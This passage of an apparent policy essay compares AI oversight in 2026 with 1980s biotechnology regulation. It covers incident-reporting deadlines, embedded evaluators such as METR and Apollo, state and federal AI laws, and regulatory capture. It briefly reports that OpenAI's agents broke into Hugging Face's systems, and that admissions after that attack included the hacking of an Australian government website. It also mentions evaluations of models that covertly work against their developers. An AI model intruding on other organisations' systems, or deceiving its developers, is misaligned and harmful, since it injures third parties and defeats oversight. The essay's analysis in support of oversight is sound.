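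### How soon a company must report an incident

According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, the company found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI's part in the attack was in the news by 22 July.

The main reporting rules start counting only when a company learns of an incident:

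| Rule | Time allowed for the first report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Two to 15 days, with five for serious cyberattacks | Binding on companies that signed it, as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act |

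If OpenAI discovered its role on 20 July, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 23 July and a 15-day limit on 4 August. It told the public before either date, though a public statement is not a report to the responsible agency. Most of the delay came before the discovery, and these limits start only at discovery. A company with poor monitoring could therefore meet every deadline and still report an attack weeks after it happened.

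California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and stolen model weights or loss of control if someone is hurt. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into another organisation's computers without injuring anyone may not meet any of these tests. The European code fits such a case better because it names cyberattacks.

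Neither state law is designed to warn the victim. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that the admissions after the Hugging Face attack included the hacking of an Australian government website. Under SB 53, reports go to California's emergency services office, so a company could file one on time without telling Australia. The delay that matters to people whose records are at risk runs from the intrusion to the day they are told. A better rule would require companies to notify the affected organisation directly and to give the dates of the event, the discovery and the notice, so that outsiders could see where the delays occurred.

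### What the embedded evaluators agreed to

The embedded evaluators promised in September were supposed to see problems earlier. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to the six as they would to colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

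OpenAI followed on 16 November with four evaluators, named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. By early December the two programmes looked like this:

| Evaluator | Status | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Working since October | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Needs no approval; Anthropic can make narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
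| SecureBio at Anthropic | Working by October | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Accenture at Anthropic | At an early stage in October | Testing models and their behaviour | More limited rights than METR's |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four-month project announced in November | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Two reports, after redactions |
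| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, due to start in early December | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Results for released models only |
| METR at OpenAI | Planned in November | OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and its monitoring | After redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Announced in November | The internal workings of models in training | Some findings; the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

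METR and SecureBio had thus clearly started at Anthropic. OpenAI's evaluators had signed agreements but had had little time to do anything.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to the "employee-like" access Altman had promised. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff can take part and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its access as "scoped". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety research group, complained that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages.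 OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Under such a rule, the August researchers might have had trouble publishing what staff told them about the earlier message boards.

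Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the August inquiry, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back. By then, OpenAI had fired him and two other employees who worked on safety, so he may hold a grudge, but Transluce's description of its own access supports his account. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the company for setting different terms for each evaluator. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but the terms do differ, and METR's first assessment will be narrower than the one it proposed in October.

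Some of the limits are reasonable. Evaluators should not publish details that would help someone steal a model or repeat an attack. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also asked in September for time to fix problems before evaluators reveal them. Security researchers commonly allow this, but usually set a deadline so that the company cannot delay indefinitely.

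The published terms don't let any evaluator stop a training run or a release. But Transluce will give its complete findings, including what it learns about unreleased models and cannot publish, to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release. The public would still find it hard to tell whether the committee had ignored those findings.

### The small-circle objection

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR also had only about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands.

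METR doesn't accept fees from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost a lot. Gyges traces a $10 million grant that METR received through the RAND Corporation, a research institute, back to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic group whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that the funders always intended the grant for METR but concedes that he cannot prove it.

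Christiano's career shows how small the field is. He founded the organisation from which METR split off, was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Someone who already distrusts the companies won't find this reassuring, even though none of it is improper and he may well be an excellent choice for all three.

The usual reply is that evaluators must understand frontier models and have close access to them. Apollo is right that they can't investigate training from outside the company. That is a good reason to give evaluators office space and data, but it doesn't justify shared funders, and friendships are a problem even if they are hard to avoid in a small field. Choosing someone from outside the circle can create a different conflict of interest. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work and already runs a joint business group with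 it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An open letter from a group of evaluators opposes significant commercial ties of this kind. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

The best evidence about closeness comes from METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues admit in a footnote that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and much of the report is unflattering to OpenAI. Still, an evaluator who needs a company's permission to return has a reason to avoid offending it. Replacing METR with people who have no friends at Anthropic would not solve this problem, because they would need permission too.

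### Assigning evaluators

If letting companies choose their own evaluators is the problem, someone else could choose them. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a law requiring the largest developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that the government would inspect any private organisations it authorised to do the testing. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture would seem not to meet the proposed requirement for financial independence.

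Some evidence suggests that assigning auditors works. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and other economists assigned auditors to some factories at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team rechecked some of the readings. The assigned auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and those factories then polluted less. Because the experiment also changed how auditors were paid and checked, assignment alone may not explain all of the improvement.

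This would be harder to do for AI. A second team can measure a factory's smoke again, but two competent evaluators may reasonably disagree about whether a model is hiding something. Few groups are also qualified to do the work, and a company would worry about an evaluator that had worked inside its rival the month before. A common fund and a waiting period before evaluators move between companies would help with some of this. Government institutes could also train more evaluators or do the most sensitive work themselves.

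Other improvements do not need a law. Before it began work, Transluce promised to report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication. These changes would take little effort, and a company that refused them would at least have to explain why.

But a company can end a voluntary arrangement if it dislikes the results. Amodei's November proposals for a federal law would also require evaluators with employee-like access, according to Infocom, a Greek technology publication. Under such a law, an evaluator could publish an unwelcome report without losing access.

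## Moving from voluntary rules to law

In the 1980s, most federal oversight of biotechnology companies moved from NIH to agencies that could license products and punish violations. Congress passed no new law for the purpose. By December 2026, the European Union and some American states had passed new laws for AI developers, but Congress had not.

### Why the White House wrote the Coordinated Framework

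NIH was poorly placed to oversee companies that were about to sell products. Bernadine Healy, who led the White House's work on the problem, said NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee was "neither equipped nor desirous" of reviewing commercial products for the whole government. According to the National Academies, several firms had begun to bypass the committee and take their proposals straight to the agencies that would regulate the finished product. In June 1985 a federal court held that private companies did not need NIH's approval for outdoor experiments, as Fogleman notes.

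The agencies also disagreed about who was in charge. FDA and the RAC both claimed authority over gene therapy trials, and EPA and USDA both claimed authority over some engineered microbes. After a judge halted the field test of frost-preventing bacteria in 1984, companies could not be sure whose permission was enough.

A White House working group began considering how to regulate biotechnology in the spring of 1984. It published a draft that December and the final Coordinated Framework in June 1986. The Office of Science and Technology Policy describes the aim as protecting health and the environment while staying flexible enough not to impede an "infant industry".

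The working group gave two reasons for relying on existing statutes. These could protect the public and give companies certainty sooner than new legislation could, and genetically engineered products had so many uses, from drugs to pesticides, that no single statute seemed to suit them all. Members of Congress held hearings in 1983 and 1984, at which the agencies testified that their powers were adequate, though they needed clarifying. Congress enacted no specific legislation, according to the National Academies' *Historical Overview of Nucleic Acid Biotechnology*.

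The framework regulated products according to their use, not the technique that produced them. In simplified form, it divided the work like this:

| Agency | Main products | What a company had to do |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Drugs, medical devices, most foods and food additives | For a new drug, prove it safe and effective before selling it |
| USDA | Plants, animals, animal vaccines, microbes that harm plants or livestock | Get a permit before moving or releasing an engineered organism with DNA from a plant pest |
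| EPA | Microbes used as pesticides | Show that the product would not cause unreasonable harm |
| EPA | Other microbes that combine DNA from dissimilar organisms | Notify the agency before manufacture |

The FDA had the easiest job, because drug companies already needed its permission. It chose to treat every drug made with recombinant DNA as new, even if an identical drug was already on sale. This did not delay insulin much. The FDA approved Eli Lilly's product four years after bacteria first made insulin, when new drugs typically took six to eight years to approve.

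EPA had to stretch its laws further. To regulate living microbes that were not pesticides, it proposed to count them as "chemical substances" under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which Congress had written for chemicals. Under that law, a company could start production if EPA did nothing for 90 days. EPA also had to show that a product was dangerous, whereas under the pesticide law the manufacturer had to show that its product was safe.

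### What firms gained and what fell between agencies

Companies mostly gained predictability, because they knew the old laws and the framework named a lead agency where two could claim jurisdiction. Official approval was also worth money. Shares in Advanced Genetic Sciences (AGS), the company behind the frost bacteria, doubled to about $4 within a few weeks in 1985 on rumours that EPA would allow a field test, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985).

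Firms also hoped that regulation would make the public more willing to accept their products. William Ruckelshaus, a former head of EPA, argued that when people stop trusting a regulator, the companies that need its approval suffer most. A company's promise to follow NIH's advice could not reassure people the way regulation could, because they knew the company could go back on its promise.

The framework only partly unified the rules firms faced across the country. A federal permit was valid nationwide, but a state or county could still refuse to allow a test.

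Not every company wanted the change. Irving Johnson of Eli Lilly thought the RAC should remain the single overseer, with the rest of the system built around it. He objected to a plan for a committee in each agency and another above them. In October 1985, the White House replaced the proposed top committee with a simpler coordinating body. Relying on existing statutes also kept their problems in place. The law barred companies from exporting a drug for sale before FDA had approved it, and Genentech complained that this forced American firms to hand their methods to foreign partners.

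Some research had no clear regulator. In the panel discussion *Enforcement of Regulations*, Rogers, Glass and colleagues (1989) suggested that noncommercial experiments without NIH money might escape regulation. Fogleman thought the existing laws were wrong for research because Congress had designed them for finished products. She wanted a single agency to regulate biotechnology research under a new statute. In 1988 Congress's auditors recommended ending exemptions for some outdoor releases because the science behind the exemptions was incomplete.

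A later case shows how odd the gaps could be. USDA's authority over engineered plants depended largely on whether they contained DNA from a plant pest. In 2011 the department decided that it could not regulate a herbicide-tolerant lawn grass from the garden company Scotts because Scotts had used no such DNA, although its absence did not make the grass any safer. Three decades after the framework, the National Academies' *Preparing for Future Products of Biotechnology* (2017) still raised the question of whether every new product would fit a category that some agency could regulate.

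### The rooftop test

AGS planned to sell its frost bacteria as a spray called Frostban, which EPA regulated as a pesticide. Companies usually did not need a permit to test a pesticide on less than ten acres. But bacteria can multiply and spread, so EPA wanted at least 90 days' notice before anyone tested engineered ones outdoors, however small the plot. Experiments in a closed greenhouse needed no notice.

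In February 1985 AGS researchers injected the bacteria into trees on the roof of the company's building in Oakland, California, to see whether they harmed plants. The researchers did not tell EPA. The company used the results in its application for a field test on strawberries, which EPA approved that November.

The rooftop test became public early in 1986. John Bedbrook, the company's research director, told a House subcommittee that his staff had not considered it a field test, because they believed the trees would contain the bacteria. He conceded that they should have notified EPA, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Should Have Been Notified of Bacteria Test, Official Admits*. Synapse's *Frosty plants* explains that EPA objected because bacteria could leak out with the sap and insects feeding on the sap could spread them.

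In March EPA suspended the permit and proposed a $20,000 fine. It accused the company of knowingly falsifying its application by omitting that one tree had developed a canker, a plant disease, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sends biotech industry a warning to obey federal rules*. EPA later reduced the charge to a failure to report the test conditions adequately, dropped its claim that the bacteria had harmed the trees, and cut the fine to $13,000. After AGS repeated the tests indoors, EPA let the field test go ahead in September, as the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Gives Genetics Firm Go-Ahead for Outdoor Bacteria Tests* (1986) reports.

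The fine was trivial, but the suspension lasted about six months. NIH could not have imposed either penalty on a company that received no NIH funding. EPA acted three months before the White House published the framework, which supports the working group's argument that existing laws would give quicker protection than a new one.

The case also shows how much a regulator with legal powers can miss. EPA approved the strawberry test nine months after the rooftop experiment, apparently without knowing where the data came from, and investigated after the company's own admission. An agency that licensed AI models based on developers' own tests would have the same weakness unless it checked how the developers ran those tests.

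EPA had approved the test, but Monterey County, where AGS had planned it without consulting local officials, refused to allow it. The company sprayed strawberries in another county in April 1987, five days before Lindow sprayed his potatoes. At least one later company briefed local politicians and held town meetings before testing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests*. Richard Godown, who ran the industry's main trade group, said the lesson of the fine was "When in doubt, call EPA."

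### AI rules in force by December 2026

The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models there to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from August 2026. It can now order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

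California's SB 53 depends less on the regulator's judgement. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois has also legislated on frontier AI.

The federal government has acted more abruptly, with a June 2026 directive that took two of Anthropic's models offline. An order to one company can work quickly, but it gives competitors no general rule to follow.

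| Measure | Whom it binds | From when |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Companies offering such models in the EU | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | January 2027 |
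| June 2026 directive | Anthropic, for two models | June 2026 |
| White House accord | Nobody in law; six companies promised to follow it | September 2026 |

President Trump has tried to limit the states' role. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can make the law costly to keep. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

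A frontier AI bill in Utah passed a House committee without dissent and then died in the state Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House had written to the Senate majority leader to oppose it. The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to try again.

### Federal bills before and after the November elections

The main dispute in Congress has been over preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A June 2026 House draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

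The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July with four colleagues. Like California's law, it covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and it imposes more duties on larger companies. The largest would have to undergo continuing assessment by licensed independent organisations, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

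The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). In return, states could not impose new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. These areas cover most of what the state laws on frontier AI require.

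In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a stricter bill that would pause advanced AI development until Congress created an agency to protect the public. That month, McDaniel (2026) found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate than before, but doubted that they would do it quickly.

In November the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, starting in January 2027. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would let states set stricter rules than the federal law but not more lenient ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

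None of this is legally binding yet. The president can veto a bill, and the Democrats lack the two-thirds majority in each house needed to override him. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects some openings for bipartisan agreement but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

Like biotechnology firms in the 1980s, technology companies want a single set of national rules. Matt Schruers, who leads one of their trade groups, said on a panel on 1 December that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach". Fiefia, on the same panel, would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government but opposed a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

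A federal minimum standard would give AI companies less uniformity than they want, since each state could still add its own requirements. Biotechnology companies also faced uneven rules under their federal framework, as AGS found in Monterey County, but the industry still grew.

### Why AI needed new statutes

The White House could build the 1986 framework from existing laws because many of biotechnology's first products already needed a federal agency's permission. General-purpose AI models don't need any federal agency's approval before release. FDA can review a medical device that contains AI, but the same model may also write software and answer legal questions, so dividing responsibility by use would leave no agency responsible for the model itself.

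A model can also do damage before anyone sells it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Fogleman's complaint that product laws fit research badly therefore applies more strongly to AI. The newer laws mostly deal with this by regulating developers, and coverage depends on the amount of computing used in training.

Legislation has come faster for AI. The Coordinated Framework came ten years after the NIH Guidelines, but California's law took effect less than two and a half years after Anthropic published its first safety framework. The biotechnology agencies took over after most fears about laboratory work had faded, so they could concentrate on outdoor releases and new products. AI regulators, by contrast, are starting as incidents become more serious.

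### Whether voluntary rules prepared, delayed or shaped the law

Good evidence suggests that NIH's rules helped the agencies develop their own. EPA and USDA each set up an advisory committee modelled on the RAC. USDA adopted the NIH Guidelines, with some changes, as its rules for agricultural research, and according to the framework, other agencies also based their policies partly on NIH's experience. By 1986 officials had seen a decade of experiments and knew which ones they could safely exempt.

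It is harder to show that voluntary compliance delayed a law. The bills to cover private firms failed in 1977 and 1978, before NIH offered companies its formal scheme in 1980, so the scheme cannot explain their failure. Scientists' earlier compliance with the Guidelines may have helped defeat the bills, but so did growing evidence that the work was safe. When Al Gore argued against new legislation in the mid-1980s, his reason was that the agencies already had enough power, not that companies had behaved well.

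The EU and California both passed AI laws after the leading companies had made voluntary promises, so such promises don't prevent legislation. They may still delay it. Congress has passed no frontier AI law in the three years since the first White House commitments, but a dispute over preempting state laws could also explain that. Better evidence of delay would be a lawmaker who backed a bill and then dropped it, citing a voluntary agreement.

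An unusual feature found in both a company's policy and a statute is better evidence that voluntary rules set the law's content than a requirement any sensible legislator might think of, such as incident reporting. The main instrument in California's SB 53 is a document very like the safety frameworks that companies had invented for themselves, and the law leaves much of the document's substance to the company. The threshold of 10^26 operations, which helps determine which developers are covered, came from the government. President Biden used it in his order of October 2023 to decide which developers had to report to the government, and both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act have kept it, although President Trump revoked the order.

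It should become clearer in 2027 whether the frameworks also prepared companies to obey the law. If they did, developers that published one voluntarily should meet New York's and California's requirements sooner, and with fewer violations, than similar companies that did not. Congress's response to the White House accord that year should also help show whether the accord delayed legislation. The accord will have helped legislation along if members turn its four duties into law, but delayed it if they cite the accord as a reason to drop the FRONTIER Act's audits.

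## Testing claims that agricultural biotechnology captured its regulators

Since the early 1990s, critics have accused biotechnology companies of steering the federal rules on engineered crops in their favour. Some say the companies got rules too weak to protect the public, while others say large companies welcomed rules that small rivals could not afford to follow. Both are charges of regulatory capture, which is hard to demonstrate.

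### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

The best-known account of capture is Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argues that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Stigler reasoned that an industry with political influence does better to ask the government for rules that keep newcomers out than for cash, because cash would attract newcomers who would share it. His examples include the federal board that regulated airlines, which had not let any new major carrier start up since 1938.

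He also had evidence on trucks, whose size and weight every American state limited in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways carried freight over distances too long for trucks to compete yet. Concern for the roads can't explain why Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

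Stigler went further, though, and held that one should work out the purpose of a regulation from its effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that almost any regulation makes somebody better off, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find some. ProMarket, an economics website, also counts overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Carpenter and Moss would require anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

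1. Say what the public interest is, specifically enough that someone could prove the claim wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry meant this to happen and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the move.

By this standard, neither a motive nor a benefit is enough to show capture. The standard will miss some real cases, because companies seldom write down that they intend to work against the public. Carpenter and Moss accept this because they think people diagnose capture too often. But a yes-or-no test discards a lot of partial evidence, so it helps to use three verdicts. A claim is shown if the evidence meets all three conditions. It is plausible if the evidence meets some of them and leaves the others open, and unsupported if there is little evidence beyond a motive or if the known facts count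 against it.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, from strong capture, where abolishing the regulation or replacing it entirely would serve the public better.

Stigler mostly had in mind rules that keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss call the opposite "corrosive" capture, in which companies get rules or enforcement weakened. In their closing chapter, they argue that the older view has become hard to reconcile with modern health, safety and environmental regulation. Critics who allege corrosive capture of crop regulation need evidence that the rules protected people too little, while critics who allege that large firms used the rules against small ones need evidence that the rules cost more than safety required. Both charges could be true of different agencies, but evidence for one is usually evidence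 against the other.

### Monsanto asks for rules and then for fewer

Monsanto, the leading company in the field, sold herbicides and wanted to sell seeds for crops that could survive them. In January 2001 the New York Times reported that four Monsanto executives had visited Vice President George Bush in late 1986 and asked him to regulate engineered crops, though the company had none to sell yet. They feared that without government rules the public would be too nervous to accept the products. According to the newspaper, Monsanto later gave up this cautious strategy and wanted its foods on the market quickly, and the White House then pushed through a policy that left companies largely to police themselves.

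This is good evidence of what Monsanto did and wanted, but weaker evidence of what caused the policy. The visit came several months after the White House published the Coordinated Framework, so it cannot have produced that document. The Reagan and Bush administrations also favoured light regulation of most industries, regardless of what biotechnology companies requested. Marden's *Risk and Regulation* (2003) traces how successive administrations shaped policy on engineered food.

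The 1986 request also does not fit the second condition well. A company that wants to reassure its customers and a public that wants safe food may well want the same rules. Monsanto's later request for speed is more suspicious, because by then it had products to sell and delay would cost it money.

Henry Miller, who worked on biotechnology at FDA until 1994, told the newspaper that the agencies had done exactly what big agribusiness asked of them. Miller thinks much of the regulation was unnecessary, and he was objecting that companies got rules they should never have had, although people who think the rules are too weak like to quote him. The evidence shows that Monsanto sought more regulation and later sought less. It is plausible that its lobbying changed policy.

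### FDA's 1992 policy on engineered food

American law requires a company to get FDA's approval before it adds a new substance to food, unless experts generally recognise the substance as safe. In May 1992 FDA announced that it would presume the genetic material added to engineered plants qualified for this exemption. According to *Alliance for Bio-Integrity v. Shalala* (Kollar-Kotelly, 2000), the agency reasoned that engineers add DNA, which is already in every living thing that people eat. FDA could still demand a petition for approval if the new gene made the plant produce something very different from what is already in food. The agency recommended that companies consult it before selling an engineered food, but it required neither consultation nor a label.

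The lawsuit that challenged this policy made memos from FDA staff public, and MetroActive, a California weekly, quoted several in 1999. In October 1991 E. J. Matthews of the toxicology group warned that engineered plants could contain unexpectedly high concentrations of natural poisons. In January 1992 Linda Kahl, a compliance officer, wrote that the agency was "trying to fit a square peg into a round hole" by insisting that engineering and ordinary breeding did not differ. She said the agency's technical experts believed the two carried different risks.

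Louis Pribyl, whom the plaintiffs identified as an FDA microbiologist, called the assumption that engineered foods would have no worrying side effects "industry's pet idea" and said no data supported it, according to a press report reposted by IATP, a farm policy institute.

It is easy to read too much into these memos. Different risks are not necessarily greater ones, and Kahl also wrote that, for all anyone knew, the risks of engineered food might be lower. Pribyl and several others conceded that the side effects might be no more dangerous than those of ordinary breeding, but they wanted FDA to check. Kahl later wrote *FDA's Policy on Foods Derived From New Plant Varieties* with Maryanski and Flamm. The article explained the policy to the public, though doing so was presumably part of her job.

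The FDA staff's unease reflected a real gap in the science. Pelletier (2005), in *Science, Law, and Politics in the Food and Drug Administration's Genetically Engineered Foods Policy*, points out that nobody knew whether genetic engineering caused unintended changes more often than breeding did. The FDA also could not tell producers how to screen for unexpected allergens and toxins.

The plaintiffs, a coalition that included scientists and religious leaders, lost on every count in September 2000. The judge ruled that critical comments from junior staff do not invalidate an agency's final decision. FDA had argued that the plaintiffs picked a few remarks from a 44,000-page record, and that the final policy addressed those remarks. She refused to consider statements from outside scientists that FDA did not have in 1992.

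The judge in this case had to decide whether FDA's reading of the law was reasonable and whether its decision was arbitrary, not whether the agency had been captured. Courts defer heavily to agencies on technical questions, so either a captured agency with competent lawyers or an honest one could pass that test. The ruling therefore does not clear FDA of capture, though the agency's defenders sometimes cite it as if it did.

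One of her findings does bear on capture. She accepted FDA's argument that it had regulated engineered foods no differently before 1992, so the policy did not relax an existing rule. If there was a shift, it was between what some FDA staff wanted and what their superiors published.

The White House was openly involved in FDA's policy decision. BioWorld, a trade publication, reported in 1992 that the policy was the main part of a three-part plan President Bush announced that February for getting engineered products to market. Vice President Dan Quayle's Council on Competitiveness was trying to deregulate the industry. *Another rejection of Quayle* (Herbst, 1993) reports that after the change of president, FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, assured Congress that the policy did not carry on the council's legacy. But Kessler had led FDA when it issued the policy, so he was defending his own decision.

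It is reasonable to think the public interest requires companies to at least tell FDA about a new kind of food before they sell it. FDA came to share this view, and two days before President Clinton left office it proposed to make advance notice compulsory (FDA 2001). It never finalized the proposal, and its *New Plant Variety Regulatory Information* still describes its consultations with companies as voluntary. Gurian-Sherman, a scientist at a consumer group, argued in *Holes in the Biotech Safety Net* that this arrangement did not assure the safety of the food.

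There is a defensible account of the public interest, and some evidence that senior officials settled for less than it required. The evidence that companies caused this is mostly circumstantial, because a president's existing wish for the industry to grow would explain the policy nearly as well. Corrosive capture of the 1992 policy is plausible, but the evidence falls well short of showing it.

### Michael Taylor and the growth hormone

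Michael Taylor's career is probably the most cited evidence of capture. He started as a lawyer at the FDA in 1976 and left in 1981 for the law firm King & Spalding, where he built up a group whose clients included Monsanto. In July 1991 he returned to the FDA as deputy commissioner for policy.

In 1994 three congressmen asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, to examine whether conflicts of interest had influenced FDA's approval of a Monsanto drug, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflict of Interest Alleged in BGH Approval*. The drug was a version of the cow's own growth hormone, made with recombinant DNA, that could raise milk production by as much as 20 percent. Besides Taylor, the inquiry covered Margaret Miller, who had worked on the hormone at Monsanto, and Suzanne Sechen, who had used a Monsanto version of it in her graduate research.

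Murphy (1994), GAO's acting general counsel, reported that an investigation covering more than 40,000 pages and 54 interviews found that Taylor, Miller and Sechen had no conflicting financial interests. Taylor had withdrawn from everything related to the application, and colleagues confirmed that he would ask them not to discuss the hormone in front of him. Miller had helped draft FDA's answer to a petition to stop sales of milk from treated cows. Sechen had reviewed two of her own published articles, which raised questions about her objectivity, but the approval did not depend on those articles.

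Taylor did sign FDA's guidance on milk labels in February 1994, after the one-year restriction on dealing with a former client had expired. The guidance let dairies state that their cows had not received the hormone, but warned that the statement might mislead consumers without some context. The warning suited Monsanto, which did not want shoppers to think that milk from treated cows was different. The officials who wrote the guidance told the investigators that Taylor had managed the process and had not tried to influence the content. A federal court also ruled that consumer demand was not enough to require labels on the milk, according to animallaw.info.

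BioWorld reports that FDA took the findings as an exoneration and that Monsanto called them the fifth such result in three and a half years. FDA's reading is fair on the narrow charge that officials with ties to Monsanto corrupted the approval, which is unsupported. The approval was also not hasty, since Monsanto applied in 1987 and FDA approved the drug in November 1993.

The scientific evidence was more mixed than the ethics findings. Cows given the hormone get more udder infections, which farmers treat with antibiotics that can end up in milk. GAO's *Recombinant Bovine Growth Hormone* (1992) had advised FDA to withhold approval until it settled the question of antibiotic residues. Kessler reopened the question early in 1993, but senior officials in FDA's veterinary centre thought the evidence did not justify the concern, and FDA approved the drug. Canada refused to approve it in 1999 because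 of the harm to cows. Competent regulators can disagree about that harm, so the different decisions do not show that either regulator was captured.

The inquiry did not cover the 1992 plant policy, for which Taylor's critics blame him most. Taylor told the investigators that he had represented Monsanto on its plant biotechnology work. When he joined FDA, he promised that for a year he would stay out of matters in which Monsanto was a specific party, such as a product application. The ethics rules did not count a policy for the whole industry as such a matter, so he could lawfully have worked on the 1992 policy during his first year, although Monsanto stood to gain from it as much as any company did.

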